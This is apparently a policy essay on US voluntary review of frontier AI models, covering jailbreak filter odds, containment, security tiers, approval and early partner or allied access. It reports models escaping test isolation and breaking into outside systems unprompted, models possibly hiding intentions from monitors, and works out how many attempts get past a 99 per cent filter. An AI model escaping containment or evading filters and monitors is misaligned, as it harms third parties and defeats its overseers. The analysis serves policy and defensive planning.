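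The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already chosen at launch to have Fable 5's classifiers refuse many requests that were probably innocent. It calls these refusals a safety margin, because someone who gets slightly past the filter will usually reach only material that was unlikely to do harm. Anthropic says Amazon's technique reached only material within this margin. The company acknowledges that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

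### What a 99 per cent filter can stop

Suppose a filter blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 69 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50.

If a filter blocks 99 per cent of attempts, an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of getting past it, and a patient person could make that many in an afternoon. The number rises to 77 if the filter blocks 99.1 per cent and to 693 if it blocks 99.9 per cent, yet "over 99 per cent" could describe either filter. Testers would have to see 299 blocked attempts in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was above 99 per cent, and Anthropic did not say how many trials it ran.

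Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. If a filter always blocks a particular request, repeating it achieves nothing. Suppose a filter always stops 99 attackers in a hundred and never stops the other one. If each attacker makes 69 attempts, the filter blocks 99 per cent of all attempts, and only one attacker in a hundred succeeds. If the attempts were independent, about half the attackers would succeed.

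Attackers also learn from their failures. If the chance of success starts at 1 per cent and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, an attacker has an even chance of having succeeded at least once after only 11 attempts. If one attacker succeeds and tells others how, those others may succeed on their first attempt.

The developer can respond by closing an account after, say, five blocked requests. Each account then gives the attacker about a 5 per cent chance of success, so the attacker needs 14 accounts for an even chance, instead of 69 requests from a single account. Opening 14 accounts is a serious obstacle if each requires a verified identity, but a small one if a new email address is enough.

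Monitoring adds to the attacker's work. If staff or software reviewing the traffic independently catch half of the requests that get past the filter in time to stop any harm, an attacker needs 139 attempts for an even chance of success. Many attacks also need more than one answer. If an attacker needs ten answers and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, the attack takes 1,000 attempts on average and, with the five-block rule, nearly 200 accounts.

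But a developer can't simply ban everyone whose requests it blocks. Suppose 100 of a million daily requests are malicious, and the filter catches 99 of them but also wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. It then blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about one blocked request in a hundred comes from an attacker. Most of the accounts closed under a strict five-block rule would probably belong to programmers. Fable 5's wide safety margin makes the model harder to misuse, but it also means that more harmless requests are blocked, so a block is weaker evidence of bad intent.

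The seriousness of the attacks that succeed also matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four points: how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The first point matters most, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools can't get a high overall rating. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

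On that scale, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline might score zero for ability gained, given Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same. But Anthropic helped found the forum and had proposed nearly the same four criteria in June, when it wanted to show that the episode was minor. The scale also becomes more lenient as freely available models improve, because a jailbreak that unlocks the same dangerous skill will score lower even though the skill can do as much damage as before.

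Other models' safeguards also fail. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, obtained detailed plans for violent attacks from all four commercial AI platforms it tested, each in under 12 hours, according to Mediafax's *Avertisment în SUA*. Google replied that the investigators had used older models, and Anthropic did not dispute that a determined user could get dangerous content from an AI system.

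### Containing a model under test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, having reduced their safeguards as developers do for CAISI's tests. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Anthropic later confirmed three break-ins by its own models.

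A standard that applies shortly before release comes too late to prevent an escape during testing or internal use. Heron's developer would probably run hacking tests in January and let its engineers use the model from 1 February, but the government's review starts on 2 March. An escape in January would harm people before any official had seen the model.

Several governments and campaigners have reached the same conclusion. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The British institute wants to help developers agree on better practices, not impose them. In Parliament, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) includes controls on training, internal deployment and containment among the gaps it identifies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory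 AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Australian plan to require security controls at every stage. Ministers announced the plan the day they released recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. In the United States, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate in September for examinations before both internal and external deployment.

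Officials could still learn about containment from a pre-release review if the agreement required the developer to hand over its record of escapes and near misses. The record would not help the victims, but it would show evaluators how Heron behaves when its restrictions fail, which a 30-day test might not reveal.

Government testing creates the same danger, because its evaluators also give hacking tasks to models without safeguards and rely on isolation to contain the results. A model that escaped from OpenAI's test environment might also escape from CAISI's. Any containment rules should apply to both sides, and the agreement should specify who pays if a model escapes during an official test.

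OpenAI has since changed its methods. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company should train frontier models without live internet access. It describes sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines that separate the model from the computer underneath, and network barriers around the whole cluster. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out. The company says it should not rely on sandboxing alone, so it monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools.

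Having OpenAI's strongest current models search for a way out is a much better test of the barrier than an engineer's assurance, but the barrier will have to hold the next model. Monitoring could catch an escape that nobody foresaw, unless the new model also learns to hide its intentions from the monitor.

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before external release. If Heron's developer did the same, the first review would happen before 1 February. A voluntary agreement could set the same deadline for containment and leave the misuse tests until the safeguards are nearly finished.

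### One minimum or several tiers?

The simplest standard would be a single minimum for every covered model. McKinney and Python (2026) point out in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that AI break-ins may feel new, but good cybersecurity practices have existed for a long time. A minimum based on those practices would take fairly little work to write and would be easy to explain. A large technology company would also find it hard to call that minimum unreasonable.

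A single minimum level of security works badly when models' abilities differ greatly. If officials set it high enough for a model that can attack power grids, a small developer whose model barely falls under the standard has to pay for protection it doesn't need, but a level set for that developer won't protect the most dangerous weights. Tiers avoid this by requiring more protection for more capable models.

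OpenAI's policy has two main tiers. According to Future AGI's comparison, a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one at the Critical level needs them during development. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber ability. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, two days before the release began, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified the model as the company's first at the Critical level.

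OpenAI then gave users different levels of access. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. UK AISI switched off the cyber filters when it tested a pre-release version, according to The Next Web. The results therefore show what Astra could do for someone who stole the weights or for a customer who fully bypassed the filters. Because the public and restricted versions presumably share weights, OpenAI has to protect those weights according to what the unrestricted model can do.

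The case also shows that Critical safeguards are hard to time. They have to be in place during development, but a developer may not know that a model is Critical until much of that development is over. OpenAI reduced this problem by tightening its controls when it could no longer rule out the Critical level. An agreement could copy that rule and require the developer to produce evidence before relaxing the controls. OpenAI also says it is delaying the release of models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

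*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, would let the government set the tiers for all companies. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would be based on how the government already sorts nuclear facilities by hazard and laboratories by the danger of the germs they handle. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners stationed at the companies would have full access to facilities and models and check that the safeguards matched the level.

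The proposal covers all three security requirements, and its examiners would be present while developers build their models. But its comparison with germs is weaker than it looks, because a laboratory usually knows which virus it is storing, while a model's abilities may surprise its developer and change with further training.

Critics of tiers point to the same weakness. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, objects that Amodei's plan depends on capability thresholds, which he says nobody can enforce yet because the measures needed to block a model are still in development. Desai is right about blocking, since officials need a strong test result to justify stopping a company. But they need less certainty to ask for stronger security. If a ten-run test can't show whether Heron belongs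 in the second or third tier, they can ask for third-tier storage while the tests continue.

How long a safeguard takes to build should also affect when the tier is set. Anthropic built Fable 5's new filter within 18 days, but nobody can rebuild a data centre that fast. Developers therefore have to choose weight protection based on a forecast of the model's capabilities, perhaps before training starts. They can adjust filters and account rules later, when evaluators know what the model can do.

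### Who decides that a model has passed?

Under the order, nobody decides whether a model is secure enough to deploy, so the choice to release it stays with the developer. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that officials mainly want advance notice of what is coming, and that few people expect anyone to be able to certify a model as "safe".

CAISI's researchers tested Anthropic's safeguards, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick decided in June that they were sufficient. In a letter quoted by Semafor, he wrote, "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He didn't say what made them appropriate. His finding applied to a list of organisations, so safeguards that were good enough for a bank on the list could be inadequate for another bank.

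At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These people know the model far better than Lutnick could, but they belong to an organisation that wants to release it.

The proposed American AI Security Act would leave the deployment decision largely to the NSA, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would make it much harder for the government to stop a release. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. A developer with mediocre filters could easily stay below that threshold.

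MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal for independent auditors to check a model against federal safeguards before release. A panel advising California's governor also favours auditors, and suggests the state might assign them so that AI companies don't choose their own. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

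Different bodies can judge different requirements. The NSA knows how foreign agencies steal secrets, so it is well placed to assess the protection of Heron's weights. CAISI has already tested safeguards against misuse. Whoever assesses containment must be able to inspect the developer's test systems in January, which neither agency could do under a review that begins in March. For each requirement, the agreement could name the official who signs the finding, the version of Heron it covers and the attackers the official considered. If the developer later removed a filter or opened the model to a new group of customers, both sides would know which finding no longer applied.

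## Who should get a covered model before general release?

Heron's twenty partners get the model on 1 April, a month before the public. The case for this staged access is that defence takes longer than attack. An attacker with a strong hacking model needs to find and use one flaw in a hospital's software, while the software's maker has to find the same flaw, write a patch and persuade the hospital to install it.

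### When a head start helps

Staged access works only if the partners can find flaws and get fixes to the people who run the software before the model's general release.

Suppose a partner takes one week to find and confirm a flaw and two weeks to write and test a patch, and its customers then take six weeks to install it, for a total of nine weeks. A six-month head start is ample, but a 30-day one ends nine days after the patch comes out, when most customers are still exposed. Those customers may be worse off than before the patch, because attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was.

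A longer head start doesn't help if the model finds flaws faster than people can repair them. If it finds 15 a week in a program whose maintainers can repair ten, 130 flaws remain open after six months, and the list of them becomes worth stealing.

The head start ends when attackers can use an equally capable model without effective safeguards. It can continue after general release, since a public model with good safeguards gives attackers only part of what the partners had. In June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Counted from Mythos's first release to partners in April, that implied a head start of eight to fourteen months.

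### Project Glasswing

The order's "trusted partners" had a precedent in Project Glasswing, which began two months before Trump signed the order. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* notes that the framework closely resembles the project.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners on 7 April: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. They were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces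 of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many were in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose them based on how much harm an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

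About 50 of the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of May 2026. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model in an earlier version. By July the partners' total had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

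Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had also been scanning open-source projects, and by 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It pointed out that the usual 90-day period for repairs had barely begun and that some patches go unannounced. But it also said some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

The later figures don't suggest that time solved the problem. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, tracks Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws it reports. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported 202 fixes in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* put the total at 217 by 2 November, with another 4,866 validated flaws reported to maintainers but still open, a repair rate of about 4 per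 cent.

The partners' own record may be better. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 9,300 patches, against some 135,000 flaws found by the partners and Anthropic. One patch can close several flaws, so the share repaired could be well above the 7 per cent these numbers suggest. The partners' figures come from a survey of only 33 organisations, and outsiders can't check them.

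Control over the code seems to make a big difference in fixing flaws. Mozilla could repair Firefox because Firefox is its own product. In May, Anthropic reported that companies using one of its public models had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributed this largely to the companies working on their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

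On 24 June, two days before the preview began, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government had asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to The Information. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Altman also spoke on 24 June to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

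OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, announced a limited preview of three models: Sol, the strongest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI said it had accepted the government's request as the best route to broader availability within weeks. It didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default, because such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, which was that benchmarks can't capture every way someone might use a model or combine it with other tools. But since Altman had wanted an open launch, the government's request was probably decisive.

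Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports the company's explanation that it supplied names and officials gave feedback. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, drawing on The Information, describes approval customer by customer. A White House official later told Axios that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". All of these accounts could be accurate, because if OpenAI drops every name that officials dislike, their feedback amounts to approval even without a formal permit.

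OpenAI did not name the first 20 or so organisations to get access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. While CAISI ran further tests, OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, the company announced general release for 9 July, and Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* quotes the company as saying it was already expanding the preview globally.

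The preview gave defenders little head start. It lasted 13 days, and Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch. Nobody outside the process can tell whether any of the 20 organisations maintained important software. The stated purposes did not require partners who could fix software flaws. OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse without obstructing legitimate work, and TechSpot reports that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile users had access.

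Defenders in Glasswing, at least, may not have needed much more time. They had been using Mythos Preview for 80 days when Sol's preview began, and OpenAI rated Sol as only competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits.

### Where the figure of 100 comes from

De Mooy wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (August 2026) that roughly 100 organisations "have access" under the government's process. The number comes from a 26 June Semafor report on Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which let the company restore Mythos 5 to "more than 100" American institutions. The letter lifted the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex and for their foreign employees.

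The Washington Examiner also obtained the letter and gave the same figure. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* credits the figure to Semafor and says Anthropic did not give one. Anthropic described the recipients as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers".

The figure of 100 therefore covers those who could use one company's model for a few days in June. It leaves out the 20 or so organisations with GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners under the framework, which officials hadn't finished. It is also smaller than Anthropic's own list from earlier that month, when about 200 firms had Mythos through Glasswing, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The list of 100 was out of date by the time De Mooy wrote, because both of Anthropic's models were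 available again by 1 July (Fortune, 2026).

### Choosing the partners

The order gives no test for choosing partners beyond its general aims. The Congressional Research Service gives infrastructure companies as an example of possible partners. Officials could also favour organisations that maintain software, sell security services or can keep the model safe. These criteria would give very different results for a rural hospital, a volunteer who maintains a widely used open-source program, and a competitor of the model's developer.

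| Rule | Rural hospital | Volunteer maintainer | Competing developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs critical infrastructure | Yes | No, even if hospitals use the program | Perhaps, if it runs large data centres |
| Maintains important software | No | Yes | Often |
| Sells security services | No | No | Sometimes |
| Can protect its access | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |

The competitor does best, although it needs the least help. Glasswing's launch partners included Google and Microsoft, which develop their own AI models, and leaving them out would have missed flaws in software that billions of people use. Heron's developer could reasonably admit a competitor's security team on condition that the competitor's AI researchers don't use the model or train on its answers. The developer runs the model on its own machines, so it can at least watch for suspicious patterns of use.

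The hospital qualifies under the first rule but could do little with Heron. Its staff might find badly configured machines, but they can't rewrite the records system they bought. The company that wrote that system would be a better partner, and Anthropic's June expansion included many such suppliers. The hospital mostly needs someone to test and install the patches.

A volunteer maintainer can repair the code but may not have the time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic through Glasswing. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he had analysed 34 of them by early November, and that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. If each report takes two hours to check and a volunteer has five spare hours a week, checking 45 reports takes 18 weeks, not counting repairs. Anthropic now lets maintainers request a scan and sort the findings themselves, which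 gives them more control but more work. Paying someone to check the reports first would probably help more than giving the volunteer an account.

A security firm can protect many hospitals at once, even though it owns neither the hospitals nor the software they use. It would need closer supervision than most partners because it tests its clients' defences by attacking them.

It makes more sense to select applicants by how much harm a flaw in their code or systems could do and whether they can get it repaired. They should also have to meet security requirements, which should be stricter for more dangerous uses. Anthropic moved towards this on 6 October, when it merged Glasswing into a programme with three tiers. CNA reports that open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply to the lowest tier, which is for defensive work. Only organisations can join the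 middle tier, which allows authorised attacks on systems, and Punto Informatico adds that they need phishing-resistant login methods. The top tier is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight systems, and Anthropic vets its members with the US government.

These tiers continue after general release, much like OpenAI's limits on Astra's cyber features. For a model that finds flaws, they work better than a fixed-length preview because defenders still working through a backlog don't lose their advantage on launch day.

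### Favouritism, politics and leaks

Early access is commercially valuable. A bank with Heron in April can repair its systems before its competitors do, and can also use the model to write software or analyse markets. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that by September membership of the trusted-partner programme was in high demand, although the rules were unclear. Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warns that the government may ask partners for sensitive information and continuing collaboration. Small firms may find such requests harder to accept. Nolan reports a worry among smaller and open-source AI developers that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models.

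An agreement can reduce the commercial advantage of early access by limiting that access to defensive work, as Glasswing largely did. OpenAI reported no such limit for GPT-5.6, whose partners got a general-purpose model 13 days early. That is about a quarter of the seven weeks that a leading model typically keeps its lead, by Epoch AI's figures. The advantage isn't huge, but it would matter more if the same companies got it with every release.

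Officials could also use early access to reward political allies. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which the government names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. No published evidence shows that officials have chosen partners by party. De Mooy's objection is harder to answer. She argues that without eligibility criteria, the list of partners amounts to industrial policy without accountability, and that researchers, small firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place on it.

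The order provides for officials to help select the partners, which makes the White House's reply that companies decide less convincing. Officials have a legitimate role, because they may know that an applicant has ties to a hostile intelligence service. An agreement could let the developer propose partners and let the government object only in writing and on security grounds. A rejected applicant, such as a political committee, could then appeal to a second official.

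Each partner is also another place where access can leak. If every partner has a 0.5 per cent chance of letting an outsider in during a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month is about 10 per cent with 20 partners, 22 per cent with 50 and 63 per cent with 200. In April, outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Semafor reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, but it did not report that the company had leaked anything.

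The developer can close a stolen account once it notices the theft. But an intruder who gets into one on 10 April may have a lightly guarded Heron for three weeks before the public release. The people most at risk are those outside the preview, who have had no chance to use it. Each new partner adds to this risk, so it has to fix enough flaws to justify its access. A company whose code runs in thousands of hospitals could easily do that, while one that wants Heron to speed up its own programming can wait until May.

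## What access should allied countries have?

One of the twenty organisations in Heron's preview is a British bank, and British officials and engineers may want the model too. The order does not settle whether they can have it. In August Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be one of the framework's "trusted partners". In October Conner was still asking whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

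Allied access can mean very different things. UK AISI might test Heron in March and would want a version with reduced safeguards for a few weeks. A British agency that defends government networks would want to use the model for years, and might want its own copy of the weights so that the developer couldn't see which systems it was scanning. The bank only needs a customer account. A British engineer at the developer's office in California might handle the weights every day.

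The agency's copy and the engineer's access carry the greatest risk, because someone could steal the model through either. The bank's account carries much less risk, since the developer can close it. A single rule for all foreigners will therefore be too strict for some or too loose for others. In June 2026 the Commerce Department chose the strictest rule and shut out all foreigners.

### Foreign staff and export rules

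The deemed-export rule treats disclosure to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, so whether a company needs a licence usually depends on the person's nationality. A company might need a licence to show a chip design to a Chinese engineer, but not to show it to a British engineer in the same office. The rule generally treats permanent residents of the United States as Americans.

Commerce's controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied equally to allies and adversaries. They shut out Anthropic's own foreign staff, foreign employees of other American companies, and cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). As written, the controls also covered UK AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's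 *License to model* (2026). Even with more time, identifying users from allied countries would not have helped, because Commerce had exempted no ally.

When Commerce partly relaxed the controls on 26 June, it let the listed American organisations' foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. A British analyst at a New York bank on the list could go back to using the model, while an analyst doing the same job for a British bank in London could not. That distinction makes some sense if officials trusted the listed organisations to supervise their staff, but less as a judgement about British people.

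Controls on foreign staff can also delay the repair that officials want. Suppose 40 of the 100 engineers who maintain Heron's safeguards are foreigners without permanent residence. A letter like the one in June would remove all 40 on the day the team had a flaw to fix. An agreement could avoid this by treating employees separately from customers. The developer could name the foreign employees who handle the weights, and officials could screen them before the review begins and object to particular people.

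Whether testing by allies counts as an export depends largely on where the model runs. A developer that sends a copy of the weights to London has clearly exported them, but lawyers doubt that it exports anything when British evaluators send prompts to a copy in California, for the reasons given earlier about remote access to software. Remote testing is therefore safer legally as well as physically. But Commerce treated access as controlled in June, and no court has said it was wrong, so a developer would be unwise to rely on that doubt without asking Commerce first.

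### Britain and Mythos 5.1

Since 2023 UK AISI has persuaded the leading American developers to let it test their models before release, but it has no legal power to require this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, and listed the lack of statutory powers among the gaps in British policy. The committee also observes that most of the developers are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, which would limit what a statute could achieve.

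In August the British Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of what would happen if the country lost access to the newest systems, according to a Financial Times report retold in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations only. AISI missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing two days later.

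Anthropic declined to explain. At the launch it had said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible. Some officials in London suspected that Washington had asked the company to leave AISI out, but they did not yet have confirmation. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter in which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the committee's chair that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He presumably meant that nobody had singled out his institute, but it follows that no other ally had access either.

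On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The evidence for the request is fairly good, although all three sources were anonymous.

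The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the American official says Washington wants to secure US systems before partners get the models, and calls this "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's early tests of Fable 5 and Astra seem to contradict that, unless American reviewers had already finished with those models. The request, as reported, was about the order of access, and would become a ban on pre-release access only if the American review lasted until the release.

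It is also unclear how much access AISI lost. Mythos 5.1 is the only model it is known to have missed. ITPro linked the request to three models the companies launched on 22 September (Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna), but neither company confirmed holding them back.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats the newspaper's claim that the change followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Other outlets' coverage also relied on the Telegraph, and spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. Neither government appears to have confirmed the reversal since, and it is not known whether AISI ever got Mythos 5.1. If the report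 is right, the White House could still withdraw its permission again before the next release.

### Is there a case for going first?

The American argument has some merit. A model that finds flaws in government networks endangers those networks until someone fixes the flaws, and every extra organisation with access might leak the model. Allied intelligence services may also want to learn about flaws in American networks.

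But a queue can make an early test less useful, because the developer needs time to act on the results. Suppose AISI needs three weeks with Heron. If it starts at the same time as the Americans, on 2 March, it reports on 23 March, leaving the developer a few days before the preview. If it has to wait until the Americans have used their full 30 days, it starts on 1 April and reports on 22 April. By then, twenty partners have had the model for three weeks and only nine days remain before general release, half the time between Commerce's letter about Fable 5 and the end of the controls.

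American systems also depend on foreign programmers. Daniel Stenberg, whose cURL program runs on an enormous number of American machines, lives in Sweden. If officials withheld a model's findings from him until they had secured US systems, they would delay repairs to those systems that he is best placed to make.

Delaying British access also leaves the Americans with fewer evaluators. AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget, so the US government was asking the larger team to wait for the smaller one. If officials mainly fear a leak, they could ask British evaluators to work on the developer's machines, under the same logging and staff limits as their American colleagues. That would deal with most of the risk and do much less harm than a month's delay.

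### What other allies asked for

Five days after Commerce imposed its controls, Trump discussed AI with other leaders and the heads of AI companies over lunch at the G7 summit in France. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* lists Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Google's Demis Hassabis among the guests, along with the heads of the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. Afterwards Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the group had talked about a US-led forum where democratic countries would work on safety standards. He said creating standards could help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models".

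Lehane described a bargain in which allies would accept common standards in return for keeping their access. But his is the only detailed account of the discussion, and his company would gain from an arrangement that kept foreign markets open. In the remarks Axios quotes, Trump called the meeting excellent, said AI needed careful handling and claimed a lead over China, but did not mention a forum. By September he was dismissing worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", in response to a British proposal for one set of global principles and standards. He might still prefer a forum for a few allies to a global regime.

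The European Commission objected to the June controls, arguing that security is a shared problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners. By early July an EU delegation was in the United States to arrange a regular dialogue on frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The Europeans refused to offer changes to their own legislation in exchange. At that point they were negotiating how often to meet and how senior the officials should be, rather than a right to test Heron.

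The United Arab Emirates asked to take part in writing the rules. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that strategic partners should be included so that countries apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". A say in the rules would matter to the Emirates even if they never tested a model themselves, because they want to host data centres for American companies and would have to meet Washington's security rules.

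Australia's security agencies lost access to Mythos under the June controls, as did Australians working on AI in the United States. In HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, the Massachusetts congresswoman says that Washington was wrong to withhold the model from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. She wants these partners to have priority. David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian group, welcomed that but said he understood why Americans were careful about such powerful tools. (The article has the restrictions easing after a couple of months. Commerce in fact withdrew them after 18 days.)

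Japan's and Canada's requests are less clear. Both countries belong to the G7. Japan, but not Canada, was a founding member of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025.

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration is the document that people could most easily mistake for an agreement on model access. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign a week later.

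The declaration is about supply chains. According to VOA, it covers sensitive technology (goods, software, materials, knowledge and components) and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy and computer networks. The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security. They will also set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. "Software" and "knowledge" could well include model weights, so Britain may have agreed to help catch anyone who steals Heron. Neither account mentions a promise to let Britain test it. The working group on security might be a place to negotiate one.

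### Allies' alternatives

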